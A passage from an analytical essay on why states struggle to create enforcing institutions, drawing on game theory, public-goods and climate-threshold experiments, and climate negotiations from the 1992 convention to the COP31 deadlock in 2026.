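The economist Daron Acemoglu described a general version of this problem in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). Such a theorem would hold that people with and without political power will bargain their way to efficient policies and institutions, then divide the gains. Acemoglu argued that this often fails because nobody stands above the powerful to enforce the bargain. A ruler who promises not to seize investments can break that promise once people have invested. If citizens instead offer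 to compensate the ruler for giving up power, they can stop paying once the ruler has given it up. The parties may therefore reject a deal that would benefit them all.

Sánchez-Pagés and Straub (2008), in *The Emergence of Institutions*, modeled how a group creates an enforcer. In their model, strangers meet in pairs and face a prisoner's dilemma. The group can appoint one member to enforce cooperation. The enforcer gives up dealing with the others and lives on fees from those who register. If the fees bring in too little, the enforcer abandons the job. If people can't set the fee in advance, the enforcer may charge too much.

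Which of these happens depends partly on how well people do without an enforcer. People in small, trusting societies already cooperate a fair amount and won't pay much for more, so they are less likely to create an institution, even one that would help them. Large, distrustful societies are more likely to create one, but it is also more likely to overcharge them. The five outsiders in the ten-state example resemble the trusting society because they are doing too well to contribute to something better.

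In the model, a group can sometimes keep the fee down by threatening to leave and set up its own institution. States usually protect themselves more simply, by keeping the institution weak. Taylor's example is the International Whaling Commission, which seventeen countries with an interest in whaling set up after the Second World War. They gave it no enforcement powers, and often could not agree on quotas as low as biologists recommended. In the 1950s and 1960s, whalers brought blue and fin whales close to extinction. States have created a great many institutions, so the circularity argument is much more convincing when it is about institutions that could force their members to do something costly.

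### Who decides how to decide?

Ostrom pointed out that for every set of rules, a second set determines how people can change the first. A group that can't agree on the second set may be unable to fix the first.

The United Nations climate convention of 1992, for example, requires its members to adopt their rules of procedure by consensus. The draft rules included several options for voting, one of which would have let a two-thirds majority decide matters of substance if attempts at consensus failed. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters opposed majority voting, and the members did not adopt the rules when they first met as a conference in 1995. Every conference since then has applied the draft without the voting provision and has made its substantive decisions by consensus. The members would need consensus to introduce majority voting.

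A veto is valuable to a state that expects to lose important votes, and that state can use its veto to block any proposal to remove it.

There are two partial ways around the obstacle. The convention lets three-quarters of the members present and voting adopt an amendment as a last resort. In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed using this route to introduce voting. But an amendment binds only the states that accept it, and the members have never adopted this one. The chair of a conference can also declare consensus while one or two states are still objecting. The chair did this at Doha in 2012, over Russia's protest. Russia then insisted on a discussion of how the conference makes decisions, which became a regular agenda item.

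At COP31, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, the members again failed to reach consensus on that item, as Chatterjee and Kung (2026) report for the advocacy group Third World Network in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. The item therefore passes automatically to the next conference under rule 16 of the draft rules of procedure, which the members have never formally adopted.

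States sometimes agree unanimously to give up a veto. In the Single European Act of 1986, the twelve members of the European Community agreed to decide many common-market matters by weighted majority. They were few, they already had a shared court, and each expected to gain from the market as a whole even if it lost some votes. The climate convention has nearly 200 members and no comparable court.

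### When a few states will pay for everyone

An institution doesn't need a contribution from every state. Suppose the alternative is no treaty, and the central body, once funded, can make all ten states cut whether or not they have paid. Three states could then fund it at 5 each, and because it is worth 5.5 to each of them, each would gain 0.5. If one of the three withdrew, the other two would have to pay 7.5 each, more than the body is worth to them, so it would close. Each of the three therefore has a reason to stay.

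The seven states that don't pay get 5.5 each, and the world total is 40, the same as if all ten had paid. Free-riding does less damage here than in the original dilemma because a state that refuses to pay only shifts the cost to others. In the original dilemma, the world loses a cut worth 10 each time a state refuses to make one.

This result depends on giving the body power over states that haven't paid for it, and sovereign states can refuse to accept that power. It also leaves open which three will pay. Olson had called a group "privileged" if one member gains enough to supply the good alone. Taylor extended the idea to any group with a subgroup that would gain by supplying the good, but warned that the subgroup may still fail because each member can wait for the others.

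If one state is much larger than the rest, it can create the body without waiting for the others to contribute. Suppose a large state gets 3 from each cut and the other nine share the remaining 7 equally. If all ten cut, the large state gets 25.5 after paying for its own cut. It can pay the whole 15 for the body and still gain 10.5. The other nine gain about 3.3 each after paying for their own cuts, and pay nothing towards the body.

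The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the depression of the 1930s was so long and deep partly because Britain was no longer able to stabilize the world economy and the United States was unwilling to. He believed that a single country had to do this by keeping its market open to other countries' goods, lending abroad in bad times and supplying cash in a panic. Political scientists developed his argument into hegemonic stability theory, in which cooperation among states depends on a dominant power.

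Duncan Snidal objected in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) that a dominant power need not be generous. In the ten-state example, the large state could use the body to charge each of the others almost 3.3 and keep nearly all the gains for itself. Snidal also argued that a small group of states can take over when the leader declines, or may even contribute more because they can no longer rely on it. The three payers in the earlier example show this is possible, though Kindleberger could reply that three states may spend years deciding who goes first.

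For a climate institution, authority is probably harder to obtain than money. Several governments could each pay for the satellites, inspectors and secretariat, which cost very little compared with replacing the world's energy system, but this would not give them power over other states.

### Building in small steps

Ostrom's best evidence against the circularity argument comes from the groundwater under Los Angeles. Cities, farms and companies were pumping water out of several underground basins faster than rain refilled them, which also risked letting in seawater. The law made this worse by basing each user's entitlement on past use, so lawyers advised their clients to pump as much as they could. The essay *Inadequate Equilibria vs. Governance of the Commons* summarizes what Ostrom found in three of the basins and in a nearby county:

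| Place | Problem | What the users did |
|---|---|---|
| Raymond Basin | Pumping exceeded the natural refill by 38% | After a lawsuit began, 30 of the 32 parties agreed within six months to share the cuts in proportion |
| West Basin | Pumping was three times the refill, with almost 500 parties | They signed an interim agreement after two years and reached a court judgment after 16, at an estimated cost of $3 million |
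| Central Basin | The basin was larger, with more parties | They copied West Basin's method, at an estimated cost of $450,000 |
| San Bernardino County | The area was much bigger and perhaps contained several basins | They formed no voluntary associations, and the lawsuit stopped in 1974 |

The users of Raymond Basin had already tried and failed to reach a voluntary settlement when the city of Pasadena sued the city of Alhambra and 30 other users. Nobody knew who would lose most from a judge's ruling, so a negotiated settlement began to look safer than waiting for one. The lawsuit took away the comfortable alternative that the five outsiders have in the ten-state example. The judge then turned the users' own agreement into a binding judgment.

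The users could also solve the problem in stages. In West Basin, they limited pumping under the interim agreement for seven years while they looked for other sources of water and tried to persuade the remaining users to sign. Central Basin's users, next door, could see which steps had worked and skip the ones that hadn't. Each success made the next one easier. The circularity argument doesn't account for this because it treats the creation of an institution as a single decision.

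But a court that could compel all the users already existed, so the second premise was only partly true of them. States have no such court, and the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion on climate change did not create one. The failure in San Bernardino suggests that a court isn't enough anyway, because users there could sue but had no forum to negotiate a deal. That is only one case, though, and the failure has several possible causes, including the size of the area.

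States can copy the Californians in one respect, by reusing institutions that already exist. In 1992, for example, the members of the climate convention chose the Global Environment Facility, a World Bank pilot program begun the year before, to handle its funds. Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* that institutions are harder to create than to maintain, so they can outlast the conditions that produced them.

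Suppose the ten states already have a body for some other purpose, and extending it to emissions costs 3 instead of 15. Each state then pays 0.3 and gets 5.2. That is more than the 5 an outsider gets under the five-member treaty, so all ten prefer the body and no side payments are needed. However, using an existing body only reduces the cost. An organization that collects reports or distributes money does not gain the power to punish states by taking on another subject, and the states that would have opposed a strong new body can also oppose new powers for an old one.

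### Experiments on creating a sanctioning system

Several experiments have tested whether people will create the means to punish free-riders.

In *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good* (1986), the psychologist Toshio Yamagishi studied 48 groups of four people. Members could give money to a shared project that benefited the others. In some groups they could also pay into a separate fund, which the experimenter used to fine whoever gave least to the project. Many people paid into the fund, contrary to what the circularity argument implies, and the fines raised contributions to the project. The people who trusted others least, according to a questionnaire, paid the most. This suggests that distrust can help create an institution even though it hinders direct cooperation, as in Sánchez-Pagés and Straub's model.

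In an experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), 84 participants chose between two groups in each of 30 rounds. Members of one group could pay to fine or reward one another, and members of the other could not. Each participant then decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute to their group's project. Only about 37% chose the group with sanctions at first. By the end about 93% were choosing it, and they contributed nearly all their tokens. Contributions in the other group fell almost to zero.

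This result concerns a different problem from the one states face. The experimenters supplied the sanctioning system, so the participants did not have to create it. More importantly, a contribution benefited only the members of the contributor's own group. Free-riders who stayed in the group without sanctions lost access to what the cooperators produced, so they had a strong reason to move. A state outside a climate treaty, however, still benefits from the members' emissions cuts.

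Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl studied a situation closer to treaty-making in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009). In groups of four, each person first decided whether to join an organization, which took effect only if everyone who joined then voted for it. Its members then had to contribute all their tokens to a project that also benefited people who had stayed out. Each token contributed gave each of the four people 0.4 tokens in one version and 0.65 in another.

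For people who care only about their own payoff, a three-member organization is worth forming in the 0.4 version. If everyone starts with 20 tokens, each member ends up with 24, before the cost of running the organization, while the fourth person keeps their 20 and ends up with 44. This outcome resembles the five-member treaty, but it was not the usual one. People who had joined often voted the organization down when someone stayed out, and most of the organizations that went ahead had all four members.

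The participants thus gave up a partial agreement because they would not let others free-ride on it. Chander and Tulkens assumed this response, while Barrett thought states would not choose it. It makes every person's participation necessary, so the result can be full cooperation or none. Governments seem less willing to risk ending up with none. When the United States left the Paris Agreement, the other members kept it in force.

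### When danger may come before the institution

Institutions that grow by small steps need time, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that states may not have enough. His hypothesis is that some future level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilization unless the world had much stronger policing or global governance than it has now. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and asks whether states could safely wait until such a danger came into view.

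Governments may not be able to create such an institution in time once they recognize a danger. They would have to explain why it was needed, negotiate it, settle its details and set it up. One reluctant state could delay them for many years, and by the time it agreed, another might have changed its mind. Protection could be needed soon after the danger is recognized, or even before, if governments can plausibly deny the danger or if explaining it publicly would help people cause it.

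Bostrom's main evidence is the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real risk, and the world spent more than $10 trillion on nuclear weapons, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. He acknowledges that the ozone treaty succeeded. A single powerful state could act faster than a group of states negotiating, but Bostrom notes that if one state could impose its will on all the others, a weak form of global governance would already exist.

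West Basin's users took 16 years to reach a judgment, even with a court already available. If an institution takes 16 years to build and the danger gives only ten years' warning, states have to start six years before the warning, when they have the least reason to pay. Suppose each of the ten states must pay 1.5 in advance for a body that will be worth 5.5 to it if the danger arises and nothing if it doesn't. Paying is worthwhile only if the chance of danger is above about 27%.

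In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 reply to an early version of Bostrom's paper, the economist Robin Hanson complained that Bostrom had looked for new advantages of stronger governance but not for new disadvantages. Hanson had seen no data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He also thought it unwise to reason from extreme and unlikely cases, because one can imagine equally extreme cases in which strong governance causes the disaster.

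*Dangers of Competent Governance* suggests that weak governments left room for competition between societies, which helped harmful practices die out, and that stronger governments might let such practices persist. *Beware Competent World Govt* raises the concern that a world government might be good at pursuing bad goals and at preventing rivals from emerging. Bostrom concedes much of this, saying that a world government would create a single point of failure and might never allow anyone to try a better system.

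Hanson's point about missing data is a good objection to scenarios in which one person can destroy a city. It has less force against dangers from states themselves, such as emissions or nuclear weapons, which governments can count. His worry about permanence is harder to answer, and it affects whether states will sign. If there is a 5% chance that the central body will turn on its members, with a loss of 20 to each, the expected loss per state rises from 1.5 to 2.5. The danger the body is meant to prevent then has to be about 45% likely, instead of 27%, before a state would want the body.

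## Whether a known danger point makes cooperation easier

States would need an enforcer less if free-riding itself caused a disaster. Some natural systems have a threshold, a point beyond which they change abruptly and may not recover. A fish stock can shrink until too few fish remain to rebuild it, and enough debris in low orbit could make each collision cause more collisions. States that know where such a threshold lies might hold back for fear of crossing it, even without sanctions.

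### When every cut counts

In the ten-state example, a cut costs 4.5 and brings every state 1. Suppose that unless all ten cut, a disaster also costs each of them *X*. If the other nine cut, a state gets 5.5 by joining them and 9 − *X* by abstaining, so it cuts when

5.5 ≥ 9 − *X*, or *X* ≥ 3.5.

If the other states cut, free-riding stops being worthwhile once a state would lose at least as much from the disaster as from its own cut, after counting the cut's ordinary benefit. If the others abstain, the disaster happens anyway, and a state that cuts alone loses 3.5. The danger point therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which states mainly need confidence that the others will cut.

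This works because every state's cut is needed. If seven cuts were enough, a state could safely abstain while the other nine cut. In the stable outcome, seven states would cut and get 2.5 each, three would abstain and get 7 each, and every state would want to be one of the three.

The disaster also has to be bad enough compared with the cost of preventing it. If a cut cost 12 instead of 4.5, preventing the disaster would benefit the group whenever *X* was above 2, but a state whose nine partners were cutting would join them only if *X* was at least 11. Between 2 and 11, the states are still in a prisoner's dilemma, even though they know exactly where the threshold is. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) finds a similar middle range in a model where each extra tonne costs more to cut than the last. Above that range, a treaty that includes every country is self-enforcing.

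### Not knowing where the threshold is

Now suppose the states know that the disaster would cost each of them 20, but not how many cuts would prevent it, with any number from one to ten equally likely. One more cut lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, which is worth 2 to the state that makes it. Adding the ordinary benefit of 1, the state gets 3 from a cut that costs 4.5, so it abstains whatever the others do. All ten abstain and each ends up with −20, when each would have had 5.5 if all had cut.

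If the threshold is equally likely to be at any of *k* points, the highest of which is ten cuts, a state cuts only if the loss *X* is at least 3.5*k*. That minimum is 7 with two possible points, 17.5 with five and 35 with ten.

Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be has no such effect. If the states know that they need all ten cuts, and the loss is equally likely to be 10 or 30, a state that goes by the average compares a loss of 20 with 3.5 and cuts. Barrett's example is the Millennium Bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. People knew the date but not how much damage to expect.

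In Barrett's numerical example, 20 countries must together cut 600 units to prevent a disaster. Prevention is worthwhile for the group if each country would lose at least 50 in the disaster, and each country will do its share voluntarily if it would lose at least 421. If the required cut could be anywhere between 550 and 650 units, the loss that makes prevention worthwhile rises only to 78, but the loss that makes countries act voluntarily rises to 3,150.

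That last figure follows from Barrett's formula for a country's best choice, but the table in the paper gives 9,923. For a range of only 590 to 610, the table gives 8,703, where the formula implies 590. The table seems to be mistaken. Barrett concluded from it that even slight uncertainty makes coordination far harder, whereas the formula suggests that states can tolerate a little uncertainty but not a lot.

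### Experiments with a known threshold

Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) modeled the problem as a collective-risk game. Each member of a group of six students started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached €120, they kept whatever they had left; otherwise, they risked losing it all.

| Chance of losing everything | Left after paying a fair share of €20 | Average left if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
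|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Only the first row is surprising. At 90%, half the groups failed even though success was worth five times as much as doing nothing. At 50%, players gained nothing on average by reaching the target, and at 10% they did better by missing it.

Barrett attributes the failure to the ban on communication and argues that a treaty would have solved the problem. If five players signed and the sixth stayed out, the five could pay in €84. The sixth would then have to pay the missing €36 or face the 90% risk, and would end up with €4 on average either way, instead of the €20 it would get as a member. But this assumes that the five can commit first. If the sixth could credibly refuse to pay anything, the other five would do best to pay €24 each, and the sixth would keep all €40.

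In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (2011), Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues tested the effects of communication and inequality with 240 students, again in groups of six and with a 50% risk of loss. A computer set the payments for the first three rounds. In the equal groups everyone paid €2 a round, while in the unequal groups three "poor" players paid €4 and three "rich" players paid nothing. In half of the groups, players could make two non-binding announcements of how much they intended to pay.

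| Groups that reached the target | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In the unequal groups that succeeded, the rich players paid more from the start and made up for the poor players' earlier payments. In the unequal groups that failed, the rich paid an average of €12.83 over the whole game and the poor paid €18.17. Afterwards, 90% of the poor but only 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should have contributed more. The samples were small, with ten groups in each condition, and even the rise from two successes to six is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

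### How narrow the uncertainty has to be

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip bought paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, everyone lost money. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged to buy a certain number of chips.

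| Chips needed | Loss per player | Average number bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

As the theory predicts, uncertainty about the threshold severely damaged cooperation, while uncertainty about the loss did not. When the students knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When only the threshold was uncertain, they proposed a higher target, averaging 166 chips, but 82% bought fewer than they had pledged.

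The net cost of a chip limits how much uncertainty about the threshold players can tolerate. The last chip costs €1 and returns €0.05, for a net cost of €0.95. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of *R* chips, buying that chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/*R*. The purchase is worthwhile if 15/*R* ≥ 0.95, so *R* can be at most 15.8.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges on both sides of that line:

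| Chips needed | Width of range | Result for the ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | Eight avoided the loss |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | Four were certain to avoid it, and the rest had at least a 30% chance |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | None avoided it |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | None avoided it |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | One had a 7% chance of avoiding it, and the rest had none |

The sharp change between widths of 10 and 20 strongly supports the theory. The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so they probably describe the same groups and are not an independent replication.

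Later experiments found that uncertainty had a weaker effect when people played for several rounds. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had 240 people play Milinski's game with pledges and a 90% loss. The average chance of avoiding disaster was 90% when groups knew that the threshold was $120, and 42% when it could be anywhere from $0 to $240. It was nearly zero for the widest range in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. The design explains part of this contrast, since any payment helps a little when the range starts at zero. But payments also fell less under uncertainty, by about 15% compared with about half in the earlier experiment.

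Two other versions began with the wide range and narrowed it halfway through the game, without warning. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 made no difference. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 raised the chance of success to 61%, but each version had only ten groups, so this could have been luck. Most groups still aimed for about $120, even though another $2 from each player would have made them completely safe.

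Hurlstone, White and Newell recruited 750 adults online for a larger experiment, reported in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, and put them in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens. All 25 groups that knew they needed 100 tokens reached the target, but only 64% of those that knew they needed 150 did. Contributing a fair share of the higher target left a player with 10 tokens, not much more than the 4 they would have kept on average if nobody contributed. Knowing the danger point evidently helps less when avoiding it takes most of what people have.

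Some groups in this experiment started with a threshold between 50 and 150 tokens and learned halfway through that it was actually close to 150. They contributed much more after the warning, but only 28% reached 150 tokens after a vague warning and 36% after a precise one. Among groups that had faced a range of 100 to 200 from the start, 28% reached 150.

Evidence on whether greater risk makes people cooperate is also less clear than Milinski's first results. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* describes two experiments in Spain, in 2018 and 2020, in which groups of six played one round a day for 28 days and had to spend a combined 300 points or more each day to avoid the risk of a loss. Vriens and colleagues (2024) compared the two experiments to see whether the Covid-19 pandemic had changed behavior, and found that contributions and success rates had stayed much the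 same. FORRT's replication database entry, *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, lists the outcome as mixed.

### From students to governments

Governments have some advantages over the students. They can talk for as long as they like, see much of what others have done and revise their pledges. The experiments suggest that these advantages help, but mainly when the threshold is known.

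The more members a group has, the more likely it is that at least one will break its pledge. In the two known-threshold versions of the 2012 experiment, two of the 200 students bought far fewer chips than they had pledged, and each caused their group to fail. If 20 large emitters were as reliable as those students, the chance that all of them kept their pledges would be 82%. For 193 states it would be 14%, although large states could easily make up for a small one's shortfall.

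Disasters in the laboratory also hit everyone equally and at once. Barrett cites an estimate that losing the Greenland ice sheet would raise the sea by 2 to 7 meters over 300 to more than 1,000 years. At Stern's discount rate of 1.4%, a loss 300 years away counts about one sixty-fifth as much as a loss today, so in the ten-state example the loss would have to be about 227 instead of 3.5 for a state to cut. Some states would also lose much less than others. If a disaster would cost one of the ten states only 2, that state would need a payment of 1.5 to cut, and because the others need its cut, it could demand much more.

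Unlike students playing with their own money, governments answer to voters. *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015) described a version of the game in which 18 players formed six "countries" of three. In the full study, published in 2016, players tended to elect selfish representatives, who contributed less, while fairer representatives made up nearly all of the shortfall. Domestic politics may therefore have more effect on who pays than on whether the group succeeds, at least when everyone knows the target.

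Nobody knows the danger point for the climate nearly as precisely as cooperation would require. Barrett and Dannenberg use a published estimate that the large polar ice sheets have a threshold between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. David Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022) put the threshold for the Greenland ice sheet at about 1.5°C of warming, with a range of 0.8 to 3°C. These ranges can't be converted directly into the poker chips used in the experiments, because the width that states can tolerate depends on what the disaster and the last emissions cut would cost them. But relative to their midpoints, they are far wider than the ranges that allowed cooperation in the laboratory.

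There is also more than one threshold. Luers and Sklar (2013) argue in *The difficult, the dangerous* that the idea of a single global danger point has become an obstacle, partly because it makes climate policy an abstract struggle to save the planet, separate from the risks people face now. Still, an uncertain threshold may be better than none. Hurlstone and colleagues cite another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which people cooperated more when the threshold was uncertain than when there was no threshold.

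### Whether early warnings would help

If narrow uncertainty about a threshold makes cooperation possible, research that locates thresholds could be worth much more than its scientific value. One method is to look for "critical slowing down", the tendency of a system near a threshold to recover more slowly from small disturbances. Even a warning that comes too late to prevent a disaster can help people prepare.

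Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that warnings will be enough. The signals can miss a real threshold or indicate one that isn't there, and they become clearer mainly as the threshold gets closer, when few options remain. If replacing power plants takes 20 years, a precise warning 10 years ahead comes too late for states to finish replacing them.

A timely warning may also fail, as the case of coral reefs suggests. In 2018 the United Nations' climate science panel warned that 1.5°C of warming would destroy a further 70 to 90% of them. Milkoreit (2025), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, reports that warm-water reefs have reached their tipping point and are likely to die back over the next two decades. The case is an imperfect test, because many governments would lose little from the death of reefs compared with the cost of preventing it.

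States may also disagree about whether a warning is right, and those facing the most expensive cuts have the most reason to dispute it. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer model in which players can pay to learn the threshold and pass the information on. False information reduced cooperation, especially when it came from well-connected players, and large amounts of it nearly ended cooperation. Players who had paid for accurate information kept the false information from spreading far. But knowing the threshold is never worth more to a player than the cost of its own contribution, so players buy the information only when it is cheap. States may therefore free-ride on threshold research too, which is a reason to fund it jointly.

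Renaissance Philanthropy's *Building a Coalition for a Nonlinear Climate* argues that early warning is "inert without an action space", meaning a set of measures designed and tested in advance. States could also agree beforehand what each will do if a particular signal appears, as some people have also proposed for AI. Such a plan would need little enforcement if the signal were precise and each state's part were essential, because keeping to it would then be in every state's interest. If the signal left a wide range of possible danger points, each state would again be tempted to leave the work to the others.

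## Climate negotiations from 1992 to 2026

States have negotiated over the climate for more than thirty years without knowing where its danger points lie and with no one to enforce their agreements. They adopted a general convention in 1992, binding targets for rich countries in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, and self-chosen targets for all countries in the Paris Agreement of 2015. Kyoto and Paris each removed an obstacle left by the previous agreement, so comparing the three is a rough test of which obstacles matter most.

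### The 1992 convention

Nearly every state joined the United Nations climate convention, agreeing to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate without agreeing on how much each should cut its emissions. Rich countries accepted only a loose aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The United States was among the members, but its emissions were about 15% higher in 2000 than in 1990.

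The convention gave states something like the central body in the ten-state example. It provided a secretariat, a yearly conference and common rules for reporting emissions, so states no longer had to negotiate in pairs. This lowered transaction costs but did not change the incentive to abstain. The members never adopted a voting rule, so they still needed consensus for every important decision.

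### Kyoto's binding targets

The Kyoto Protocol, as Libecap summarizes it, required developed countries to cut their emissions to at least 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012 and exempted developing countries. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy, and the United States never ratified it.

The protocol could take effect only if developed countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions ratified it. Once the United States refused, that threshold could not be met without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the European Union (EU) agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and Vladimir Putin publicly linked the two. Russia's target required no cuts, because its emissions had collapsed along with the Soviet economy.

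Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30% of it. But this penalty applied only if the country accepted a target for the next period, and it negotiated that target itself. Canada, whose emissions were far above its limit, withdrew with effect from December 2012. Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in but took no targets for the second period, which ran to 2020. Libecap's statement that Kyoto ended in 2012 with no replacement is not quite accurate, but little of the agreement was left after that year.

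Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012) estimated in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations* that Kyoto reduced domestic emissions by about 7% in the countries that kept their targets, but did not reduce their carbon footprints, which include the emissions from making imported goods. Kyoto settled each country's obligations, at least among rich countries, but gave states no reason to join or stay, and production could move to countries without targets.

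### Paris and self-chosen targets

Under the Paris Agreement, each state sets its own target and submits a new one every five years. This removed the argument over each state's share of emissions cuts, which had dominated the Kyoto talks. It also meant that President Obama could join without a Senate vote, as long as the agreement created no new binding target. For this reason, American negotiators insisted in the final hours on changing a "shall" to a "should".

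Nearly every state joined the Paris Agreement, but none has to meet its target, and the compliance committee cannot punish anyone. The negotiators hoped that regular reviews and public comparison would lead states to promise more over time. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025), most states submitted their latest pledges significantly late, several had not submitted any, and the pledges together fell short of the agreement's goals. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an assessment by independent researchers, projects 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, the same as before this round of pledges.

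The Paris Agreement therefore solved the problem of participation by requiring very little of its members, much as Barrett's theory of shallow treaties would predict. Even so, the United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026. It is also due to leave the 1992 convention in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Leaving the convention could be harder to reverse, because lawyers disagree about whether a president could rejoin it without a new Senate vote, and only its members can belong to the Paris Agreement.

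### Emissions, pledges and money

Global greenhouse gas emissions were 65% higher in 2024 than in 1990, according to European Commission data in EU Reporter. Pollution Online's *Six Of The 16 Major Emitters Reduced Their Emissions In 2025* (2026) uses the same database and reports that emissions reached a record 54 billion tonnes in 2025. These figures exclude land use, while the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) includes it and puts the 2025 total at 58.4 billion tonnes. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 but by 0.8% a year since 2016.

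UNEP no longer considers it possible to keep warming below 1.5°C throughout the century. Its best remaining scenario has warming peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C and then fall back. The pledges are far from enough for this:

| | Cut needed from 2025 levels | Cut if states carry out their pledges in full |
|---|---|---|
| **By 2030** | 18% | 5–8% |
| **By 2035** | 45% | 11–15% |

The emissions gap in 2035 is 16 billion tonnes, or 6 billion for the looser goal of staying below 2°C, according to UNEP's summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). UNEP expects 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if states keep their pledges and 2.8°C under current policies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

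Just before the Paris Agreement, Climate Action Tracker estimated that current policies would lead to about 3.6°C of warming. Its estimate is now 2.7°C, but nearly all of the drop came before 2021. The timing is consistent with the agreement having helped, but solar panels also became cheaper in the same years.

Side payments have also fallen short. In 2009 rich countries promised poorer ones $100 billion a year by 2020, but they didn't reach that sum until 2022. In 2024 they agreed to aim for $300 billion a year by 2035, a goal the main bloc of developing countries called insufficient, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 11 November 2025* (2025). No rule determines how much each rich country owes, so each can leave the payment to the others. The United States has stopped paying, as Gelles and Friedman (2026) report in *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*.

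### Who blocked the Antalya pact?

The 2026 conference, COP31, ended on 22 November, two days late, without adopting its main political text, the "Antalya pact". The draft reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal and included a global aim of raising electricity's share of final energy use to 35% by 2035. It did not mention the transition away from fossil fuels that states had endorsed in Dubai in 2023 (Das, 2026, *COP31 ends with no major deal*).

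Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the draft in the final hours, while many developing countries complained about finance. Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026) counts at least 32 countries against the draft, a figure that seems to include the EU's 27 members. The EU objected that the draft ignored the role of fossil fuels and weakened earlier commitments.

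Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU. They say it claimed the support of 130 countries and threatened to walk out unless the text referred to the transition. Groups that together included more than 100 developing countries did not back the demand, and many were willing to adopt the pact despite its weakness on finance. Much of this comes from unnamed negotiators, and Third World Network campaigns on behalf of developing countries. But the COP Observatory's *Who gets to explain a failure?* (2026), by Jen Iris Allan, who watched the final session, confirms that the figure of 130 was misleading. About that many countries had signed a letter, which was easy to do, but far fewer objected when it could affect the outcome. Allan also reports that the African Group could support the texts and blamed the texts' weakness on rich countries' unpaid promises. The draft promised to triple adaptation finance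 without naming a sum, after negotiators had dropped a proposal for at least $120 billion a year.

*COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports a third version from sources in the Turkish presidency. They said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the EU then objected to provisions on trade. The presidency had reasons to spread the blame, but if this account is right, the two sides were closer than either admitted in public. The compromise texts that the presidency circulated would help to check it.

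The first two accounts mostly agree on the facts. The EU and its allies vetoed a text that left out fossil fuels, and other groups had already made clear that they would veto one with a plan to move away from them. Under consensus, whichever side rejects the last draft appears to have blocked the deal. On another item, the other side rejected the text. Russia and the Arab Group opposed a draft continuing the members' work program on cutting emissions because it tied the program too closely to the five-yearly review of progress, according to *Failure to agree on continuation of Mitigation Work Programme* (Chatterjee, 2026).

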